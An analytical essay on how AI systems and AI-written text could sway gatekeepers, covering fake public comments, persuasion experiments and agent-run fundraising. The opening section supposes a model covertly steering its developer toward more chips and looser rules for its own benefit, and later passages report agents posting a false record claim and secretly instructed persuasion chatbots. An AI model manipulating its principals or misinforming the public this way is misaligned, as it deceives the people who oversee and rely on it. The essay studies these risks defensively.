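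Suppose an AI developer uses its own model to help plan next year's strategy. The model recommends a larger data centre and drafts a case for looser rules on chips or electricity. If executives agree, the company's lobbyists take the case to Washington, where officials judge it as the company's request. The filing names the company, and nobody has lied. This resembles the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, except that the free labour goes from the model to the company instead of from lobbyists to legislators.

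There is no public evidence that a model has deliberately steered a company in this way. Such steering would be hard to detect, because a model that gave honest advice might recommend the same data centre. The model would also benefit only if the company ran it, or a successor with the same aims, on the new chips, so a model advising Nvidia would gain little from the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent. The incentive is strongest inside companies that build and run their own models, where the first gatekeepers are the executives who read the advice. They could ask for a second analysis from people who don't use the model, but they would have their own reasons to like the model's conclusion.

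Officials have more control over chips than over whether a person or an AI model wrote a company's case for selling them. A cap on sales, a location tracker or a limit on remote access applies the same way in either case. But these limits cover only the countries and customers named in the rules, and almost all of the rules in this dispute concern China. An American developer buying chips for a data centre in Texas, for example, needs no export licence.

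## Fake comments and machine-written letters: persuading officials by volume

Anyone can write to an American agency about a rule it is planning, whereas few people can get a private meeting with the president, as Nvidia's chief executive did. Agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before deciding. This gives campaigners a reason to make an opinion look more common than it is. Firms were producing millions of fake comments several years before AI models could write convincing ones.

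### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed repealing its rules on net neutrality. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery to customers. More than 22 million comments arrived, a record. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the state's investigators judged nearly 18 million of them to be fake. Almost all the fakes came from three sources:

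- Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal.
- A 19-year-old in California, acting alone, submitted more than 7.7 million against it.
- Somebody the investigators couldn't identify submitted more than 1.6 million against it, many with addresses outside the United States.

The industry campaign therefore paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. It had hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details, to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021) quotes the investigators' finding that nearly all of these firms made up the responses instead. The firms reused names and addresses they already had, and one copied details stolen in a data breach. The investigators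 found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign cost.

The fake comments probably didn't change the decision. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, had voted against the rules when the agency adopted them in 2015, and in December 2017 the commissioners repealed them by three votes to two, along party lines. More of the fake comments opposed repeal than supported it, about 9.3 million to 8.5 million.

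Agencies must consider and address significant comments, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains, but they don't have to count comments as votes. In practice, a significant comment is one that gives a reason or fact that could affect the decision. A few detailed objections to the repeal achieved more than millions of invented ones. When opponents sued, a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019 but told the FCC to reconsider three issues. One was public safety, where the agency hadn't properly addressed concerns that local officials and others had raised.

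In internal documents, the campaign's organisers described their aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, and they don't seem to have expected to change his mind. An official who has already decided can use apparent public support to defend the decision to journalists and to Congress. Congress also received half a million fake letters. Legislators, unlike agencies, have no legal duty to respond to arguments, and they have a strong interest in how many voters care about an issue.

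### Letters written by language models

In a 2020 experiment published in 2023, the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat machine-written letters differently from human ones. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner describe how students wrote left- and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write similar ones. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent 32,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, to over 7,000 state legislators, or four to five each.

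Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters almost as often as to the students'. The response rates differed by 2 percentage points overall and not at all on three of the six issues. This is good evidence that the offices couldn't spot a machine-written letter, or didn't try, even though the model was far weaker than current ones. It is weaker evidence that the letters influenced anyone, because many offices answer with standard text, and a reply doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. An email also can't respond to a reader's doubts, as an AI system can in live conversation. And none of the letters came from a constituent with a real concern, so a campaign could have fooled the same offices by hiring students, though that would have cost more.

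Besides costing little, a language model can word every letter differently. Kreps says in Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* that people could recognise the net neutrality fakes because so many used the same words.

AI can also help choose whom to write to. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to classify bills in Congress as relevant or irrelevant to particular companies. The model output an explanation and a confidence level for each bill, and drafted a letter asking the sponsor for changes if it classified the bill as relevant. Checked against hundreds of known answers, it did better than answering "irrelevant" every time, while the previous version of the model did worse. This is a weak test, and Nay didn't test whether the letters would persuade anyone. But even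 this early model could roughly perform two of a lobbyist's routine tasks, watching for relevant bills and drafting letters about them.

### The Southern California air-quality vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to move households from gas heaters to electric ones. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for electric heaters, rising from 30 per cent in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036, and charged them a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives.

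The board usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. This time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, and it voted seven to five to reject them.

GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the local gas utility, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

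The district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and they weren't random, since people who discover a letter in their name may be more likely to answer. Staff found other reasons for suspicion. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

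CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, about 4 per cent of them would have had to send a message. That is not an implausible rate for people already on a campaigner's list, so the number of emails doesn't prove fraud. Clevinger also denied that CiviClick had used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, said he was highly sceptical of the denial. This is the best-known alleged case of AI-written comments, but nobody has published evidence that settles whether AI was used.

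It is also unclear how much the emails mattered. Insiders at the agency said the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but he and CiviClick both make money from such campaigns. The board was also under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost.

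Any of these could have decided the vote, which would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides. Planning Magazine wrote in 2026 of the emails "ultimately swaying" the decision, which is more than the evidence shows. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) more cautiously gives them "some weight". That seems right, partly because some board members also hold elected office elsewhere, such as on a city council, and so have reason to treat 20,000 emails as a sign of what voters think, even though 20,000 is only about 0.1 per cent of the district's residents.

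### Later campaigns

By March 2026 state legislators had asked California's attorney general to investigate, as CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports. (Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.) By then a similar dispute had started in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district was considering when to enforce a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Dozens of emails asked the district to study the costs to households first, and in the spring its staff recommended a year's delay.

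Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron, an oil company and council member, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council didn't answer questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the Bay Area emails to 2025, so Chevron's donation may not have paid for them. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments submitted under their names. Eighty-five letters would have gone unnoticed among the FCC's 22 million, but a local agency that seldom hears from the public may well notice them.

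Bloomberg reported in June that energy projects and environmental rules were attracting large numbers of comments written with automated tools and AI, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Some agencies were considering systems to screen them out.

Machine-written letters can also come from real people. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to scan planning applications for grounds for objection. It ranks the grounds by their likely impact, then writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee. A couple in Kent designed it after spending hundreds of hours opposing plans for a building near their home. Its customers are real residents whose arguments may be good, so checking their identities would not reduce the number of objections.

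### Checking who sent a comment

When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, the constituents named in them had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. The false emails had come through CiviClick. Checking this way works when an official has time to write back and people reply. In Southern California, 167 of the 172 people contacted didn't reply. If the district had counted only confirmed letters, it would have kept two of the 172 and discarded an unknown number of genuine ones.

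The district has since considered a secure portal for comments. If people had to confirm an address before commenting, staff wouldn't have to follow up with them later, but some people would give up and others would be afraid to identify themselves. The campaign group Oakland Privacy points out that Californians may currently speak to local public bodies anonymously or under an alias, which protects people such as a tenant who wants to criticise a landlord's plans.

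California also passed a law, SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. No legislator voted against it on the floor, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The law's text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment on rules, take part in public meetings or request government records. It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has taken part. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than an ordinary person would.

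The ban covers only part of the problem. The lead generators of 2017 copied names from lists without using AI, and CiviClick denies using AI in Southern California, so neither campaign would clearly have broken it. Companies still count as persons, so an AI agent could comment through a firm acting as its proxy. The law lets agencies use detection tools that AI developers have to provide. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a staff analysis, state law required those tools for audio, images and video, and most comments are text. According to the same analysis, no agency was treating AI systems as people anyway, so the effect of excluding them is unclear.

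The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, feared that an agency might declare a real person to be an AI system and ignore their comment or records request. After such objections, legislators added the exception for people's own use of AI. The exception helps someone with a disability who dictates a comment to a chatbot, but it doesn't give officials a reliable way to tell that person from a fake one.

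### Grouping duplicates and weighing reasons

Officials can also make fake comments less valuable instead of trying to detect them. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) explains that these include using reCAPTCHA, a test meant to stop programs from submitting forms, and software that groups identical comments. The conference also wanted agencies to be open about how they handle such comments, protect people whose names were misused, and say which kinds of comment help them most. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* adds that agencies should welcome identical comments as a single comment with many signatures.

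A reCAPTCHA test takes most people a few seconds, though it can be an obstacle for someone with poor sight. It would do little against an organised campaign that pays people to submit comments, and capable AI agents can now pass many such tests. Grouping comments does little harm to genuine participants if staff still report how many people signed, but campaigners worried that staff wouldn't. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, a response to a draft of the recommendations, objected that the recommendations might present real mass comments as a disruption. Somebody who signs a form letter may hold the opinion as firmly as somebody who writes their own.

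The conference gave this advice before ChatGPT existed, and software that looks for identical text won't group 20,000 letters that are each worded differently. In April 2026 the conference began looking for consultants for a new project on processing comments, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). It has since asked the public for views, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky*.

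Agencies have started using AI to read comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. A fake campaign can inflate a count of supporters or opponents. Sorting comments by argument would be safer, because 20,000 letters about the cost of a new heater would become one claim about cost, which staff could check once. However, a summary might leave out the one unusual fact in a genuine commenter's letter. An American appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an agency's duty to consider comments, and the same presumably applies to skewed machine summaries.

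The best protection against fake supporters is to weigh the evidence in comments and ignore how many there are, which is roughly what the law already requires of federal agencies. But this approach favours people who can afford experts, and it leaves out what people want, which should partly decide questions such as whether to choose cheaper heating or cleaner air. A writer for the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass expressions of opinion more seriously, and sees the more than 4 million comments on the 2014 Clean Power Plan, a proposed climate rule, as a sign that the public wants to take part.

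Someone who wants to stop a rule could use AI to exploit officials' duty to consider reasons, by submitting hundreds of different, plausible arguments in their own name. Staff would have to deal with every significant argument or risk losing in court, and the old rules would stay in force while they did so. An AI agent could therefore delay a limit on data centres more easily than it could win a new subsidy for them. Capping submissions per person would help only if the agent couldn't find more people to submit arguments.

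### Asking a random sample

An agency that wants to know what the public thinks can choose whom to ask. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents is accurate to within about 3 percentage points, whether the district has 100,000 people or 17 million, and another 20,000 emails to the agency wouldn't change the result. The people chosen can also hear evidence before they answer. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas brought randomly chosen customers together for a weekend to question experts and discuss how the companies should supply power in the future.

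Consulting a sample of residents costs more than reading emails and can take months. The people with the most at stake, such as a heater installer or the parent of a child with asthma, will probably not be in the sample, so an agency would still have to accept comments from people outside it. The sample is also representative only if most of the people invited take part. If residents responded at the same rate as the people the Southern California district contacted, the agency would have to invite more than 34,000 to hear from 1,000, and those 1,000 would probably have stronger opinions than their neighbours.

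## Experiments on AI persuasion: how far AI outdoes skilled people

Instead of using fake comments to make an opinion look common, an AI agent could try to persuade the decision-maker in conversation. Early experiments gave mixed results on whether AI systems are better at this than people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled earlier studies and found almost no difference on average. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, reported that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people who could earn bonuses for persuading others. The largest comparison with experts is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run with the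 support of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Contests against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, to account for any drift in people's answers when they answer the same question twice. For example, if both groups started at the same average rating, and the persuasion group ended at 60 and the control group at 47, the effect would be 13 points.

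| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds at the same task. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The experts also had a financial reason to try hard. The best persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged about £8 and was larger the more persuasive they were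 relative to AI.

AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. In the first two experiments, where it averaged 13.9, the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

The rules did handicap the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of their messages, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A lobbyist with a month to write a submission doesn't face these restrictions.

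### Why AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what AI would have written at any point. After coaching they trailed AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before. The 6.0 is measured against the AI systems in the debaters' own experiment (the 4.6 in the table uses AI's average over three experiments). The debaters' own effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

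Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while AI wrote 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The researchers think AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information faster. AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Participants who talked to the slowed AI thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of its empathy and their enjoyment of the conversation also fell, but only by about half as much. Across all the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion. After accounting for the number of claims, the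 researchers found no detectable difference in persuasion between people and AI.

This is good evidence that quantity matters, but the number of claims may not be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 had reduced its effect by 4.2 points, and if the same proportional relationship held between people and AI, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.5 points. Perhaps each human claim was more persuasive, or the debaters were better at something that nobody counted. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

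An earlier set of experiments by much the same group supports the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Many people had feared that giving the model personal information about the participant would make AI especially persuasive, but it added less than half a point on average.

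### Were the claims true?

The AI systems' claims were mostly accurate, but the most persuasive systems were less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, another AI model looked up the claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to pack in information, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. The settings that persuaded people most produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average was about 6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

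False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Models probably make false claims because they have to find a great many facts and run out of good ones.

In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A gatekeeper therefore has to look claims up rather than rely on suspicion. Even that wouldn't catch an AI agent that stated only true facts but left out important ones.

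### Donations, and what remained months later

Changing a rating on a scale costs nothing, so the fourth experiment used money. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The ratio between total donations would be smaller, since some people give without any persuading.)

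In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants got another £1 to divide, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

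This is a serious weakness for a campaign that needs votes next year. It matters less for someone seeking a grant or a licence, because the gatekeeper may decide within days and pay out any money before the enthusiasm fades.

### From the public to gatekeepers

The participants in these experiments had no duty to get the answer right, no rules about which arguments counted, no colleagues to consult, and no one to argue the other side. Most gatekeepers have at least one of these protections, and a drug reviewer has several.

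Gatekeepers also usually know more about the subject. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This difference is small, and both groups were members of the public. Somebody at the 75th percentile of knowledge about, say, a tax proposal still knows far less than a Treasury official. AI's lead might shrink much further among experts, or it might not, since an expert can also follow more of the 37 claims.

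A gatekeeper's approval is an action, and AI's effects on people's opinions are a poor guide to its effects on their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. Even so, it raised the share who signed by 16.2 points.

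The effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying well, and suggests that an AI agent would need different methods to convert a hostile official than to get a sympathetic one to act.

Another obstacle is getting people to discuss the subject at all. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some users had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It seldom did, and 40 per cent of these users never mentioned it in a conversation with the chatbot or saw it mentioned. The secret instructions moved these users' views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a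 vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

This is much more reassuring about the public than about gatekeepers. People can ignore a chatbot that brings up politics, but gatekeepers such as grant reviewers have to read what applicants send them, even when it sounds like advocacy. An official who uses an AI assistant to analyse licence applications would also give it far more chances to argue about licences than Velez and colleagues' participants gave theirs to argue about basic income.

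### Complaint handlers, grant reviewers, employers and investors

Several studies have looked at people who make such decisions, or who have made them for a living. They all concern written documents, which a person typically wrote with AI's help, and most involve models far weaker than today's. None covers a lender, a judge or an official deciding on a licence. Kreps and Kriner's experiment with letters to legislators measured only replies.

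The most direct evidence on money comes from complaints about American financial firms. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined 1,134,512 complaints filed between 2015 and March 2024. By the end of that period, detection software was marking almost 10 per cent of complaints as probably AI-written. After ChatGPT's release, firms granted relief, such as a refund or a correction, in 49.3 per cent of the probably AI-written cases and 39.9 per cent of the probably human-written ones.

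People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues also used two features of each complainant's neighbourhood that predicted AI use: internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if those features affected relief only through AI use. The features had no detectable link with relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

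In further experiments, 1,010 online participants played the part of complaint handlers. They were more willing to grant relief when AI had improved the writing without changing the facts. AI's success in conversation seems to come from the large number of claims it makes, but here the advantage came from presentation, so a page limit wouldn't remove it. That advantage may be a good thing in this case, since people with a genuine grievance and poor English had been losing out.

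The results for research grants are mixed. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential proposals from two large American universities, including rejected ones, and estimated from the wording of each summary how much of it AI had written. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, even among proposals by the same researcher. They detected no such link at the National Science Foundation.

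Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference. A researcher might work hardest on their most promising proposal, both by hand and with AI. Proposals with more AI text were also more similar to what the agency had funded the year before, which cautious reviewers may like. In July 2025 the NIH said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own original work, but such a rule is hard to enforce when reviewers can't identify AI text.

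Recruiters were harder to persuade. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at Dutch universities write cover letters to one of four multinationals, including Philips and PwC. About half the students could use ChatGPT. The companies' own recruiters, who didn't know about the experiment, gave these students' letters higher marks but were no more likely to want to interview them. ChatGPT had improved the introductions and conclusions, while the recruiters cared most about clarity and why the student wanted the job. A sample this small could have missed a modest effect on recruiters' interest in interviewing. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which letters were written with AI help.

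Employers can adapt to AI-written letters even if they can't spot them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023, the site gave some of its paying members an AI letter-writing tool. Until then, workers who tailored their letters to the job were more likely to hear back from the employer. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52 per cent. The change showed up within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. The link between hearing back and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs and reviews, strengthened by 22 per cent.

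These employers had apparently noticed that good letters had become easy to produce, and turned to work history, which is harder to fake. An AI agent that starts afresh through a new proxy would have none to show, but unfortunately an honest beginner wouldn't either.

Gatekeepers who adapt don't fully recover what they have lost. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged cover letters and business pitches, and tried to tell which writers had worked in the field. Half the writers had. The evaluators knew which texts had involved ChatGPT and took this into account. They rated those texts slightly higher, but thought the writers no more likely to be experts.

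The evaluators still made 4 to 9 per cent more mistakes about who was an expert, on the measures that Cowgill and colleagues emphasise. On the simplest measure, the average squared error, the increase was too small to detect. The evaluators were also willing to pay about $39, up from $37, for an outside check such as a background investigation. No real job or investment depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than usual. For writers from countries where English isn't a main language, AI made the judgements more accurate, because it helped the real experts more than the non-experts.

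### Length limits, written questions and opponents

If AI outdoes people by writing more, the obvious defence is a page limit. The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that a limit could remove most of AI's advantage over a skilled human applicant. AI would still be persuasive, though. The slowed AI moved people by nearly 10 points, and in the 2025 experiments a 200-word message from an AI model had about two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation with it.

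Short applications are also easier to check. If looking up a claim takes ten minutes, checking 37 claims takes about six hours and checking 12 takes two. Many gatekeepers might find two hours for an important decision, but few have six. However, a strict length limit can keep out evidence a gatekeeper needs. Frances Kelsey complained that the thalidomide application contained too little evidence. It would be better to limit the length of the argument and let applicants attach as much data as they like. An AI agent could also get round a limit by sending more applications, each of the permitted length.

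Speed helps an AI system much less in written applications than in live conversation. In a live chat, it can answer every doubt within a second, before the other person has had time to think of an objection. A gatekeeper who accepts only written applications, and sends questions in writing, sets the pace and can choose which subjects to pursue, look things up and ask a colleague before replying. Kelsey and her fellow reviewers worked much like this, although Merrell's contact man kept telephoning. None of these experiments tested written questions, and an AI agent would no doubt answer them fluently.

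Waiting before deciding may also help. In the 2025 experiments, only about 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. A reviewer who waits a month after reading the argument, then decides from the evidence rather than from memory, should be less influenced by it. This works only if the default outcome is refusal. Under the pre-1962 drug law, a month's wait would have used up half the time allowed for objecting.

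An opponent could find the false claims, which participants in the experiments could not do. Rival companies and campaign groups have a strong reason to look for them and know where to look. But this requires an opponent who hears about the application in time. A rule on gas heaters attracts opponents at once, whereas a request for a small grant or forty lines of code usually has none.

If nobody opposes a request, a gatekeeper could ask a second AI system to argue against it. This would cost little, but a model from the same developer might share the first one's mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that developers could bias such debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Two AI systems arguing at full speed would make more than 70 claims between them, so the gatekeeper would probably need to limit both.

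## AI agents asking for money

In the charity experiment where an AI model outdid professional canvassers, researchers had recruited the listeners and given them the money to donate. Outside an experiment, an agent has to find its own listeners and persuade them to give their own money. The few public attempts have mostly raised very little. In the one case where an agent seemed to win a large sum, a person chose which of its messages to publish and held the money.

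### Two charity campaigns

AI Digest runs the AI Village, an online experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer, work towards a shared goal while the public watches. In 2025 the goal was to raise money for a charity of the agents' choice. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that four agents worked on this for about two hours a day over 30 days. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984. That is about $33 an hour for the four agents together, or about $8 an hour for each agent.

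Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. The other agents achieved much less, and the organisers replaced several of them with newer models. Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also drafted a thank-you email to donors but made up the address, and a person had to explain why the email wouldn't arrive. The public could talk to the agents in a shared chat room, where some people helped and others asked for computer games or maths lessons in Spanish.

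In spring 2026 a larger group of newer agents tried to beat that total, this time for Doctors Without Borders.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Four at a time | About a dozen, not all throughout |
| Running time | About 60 hours | Similar |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | No figure given | 17 |
| Could the public join the agents' chat? | Yes | No |

The 2026 agents were far more productive. AI Digest's summary of the campaign, which a model wrote and which may contain errors, lists a 29-page website, two videos, a trivia game and a guide to getting employers to match donations. But the agents also spent weeks trying to beat the wrong record, because they had mistaken the $232 on one agent's page for the previous year's total. A post by gemini-3-1-pro, *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, announced that they had broken the record with $235, which was about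 an eighth of the actual record. Nobody meant to mislead donors, but the post gave its readers false information.

The agents still had some human help. One enthusiastic supporter reported broken links and told an agent that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. The supporter also complained that the campaign's thank-you letter generator felt a bit like lying, since the agents hadn't written the letters to anyone in particular.

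### Why the second campaign raised less

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following the agents, since followers had given most of the money in 2025. She suggests the audience shrank because the public could no longer join the chat and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty. She adds that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI systems, and warns that the two campaigns were not a controlled comparison.

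The evidence is clearest for the last of these points. The agents had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the village, and they kept doing so. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, a Claude Opus model wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, so it was largely talking to itself. Asking other agents could still help, because most of them work for somebody who has money. The "VICTORY!" post asked any agents reading it to "Tell your human to donate!" One of the 17 donors was a person who had helped an agent verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But the campaign also needed to reach people directly, and its account on X (formerly Twitter) had barely ten followers, compared with hundreds in 2025.

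The novelty may have worn off, but this is hard to test with only two campaigns. Some donors left messages congratulating the agents, which suggests they gave partly to encourage an experiment they liked. If so, even the 2025 total is more than an agent could raise once people are used to agents asking for money.

The organisers had also barred the agents from unsolicited outreach to humans without explicit prior approval, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. The agents needed approval for each post on sites such as Reddit or the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective charity. The approval tool lost every request on its first day, and approvals were slow after that. Tekofsky doesn't list the rule among her explanations, but it probably reduced donations. It may also have encouraged the agents to keep writing to each other, which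 needed no approval.

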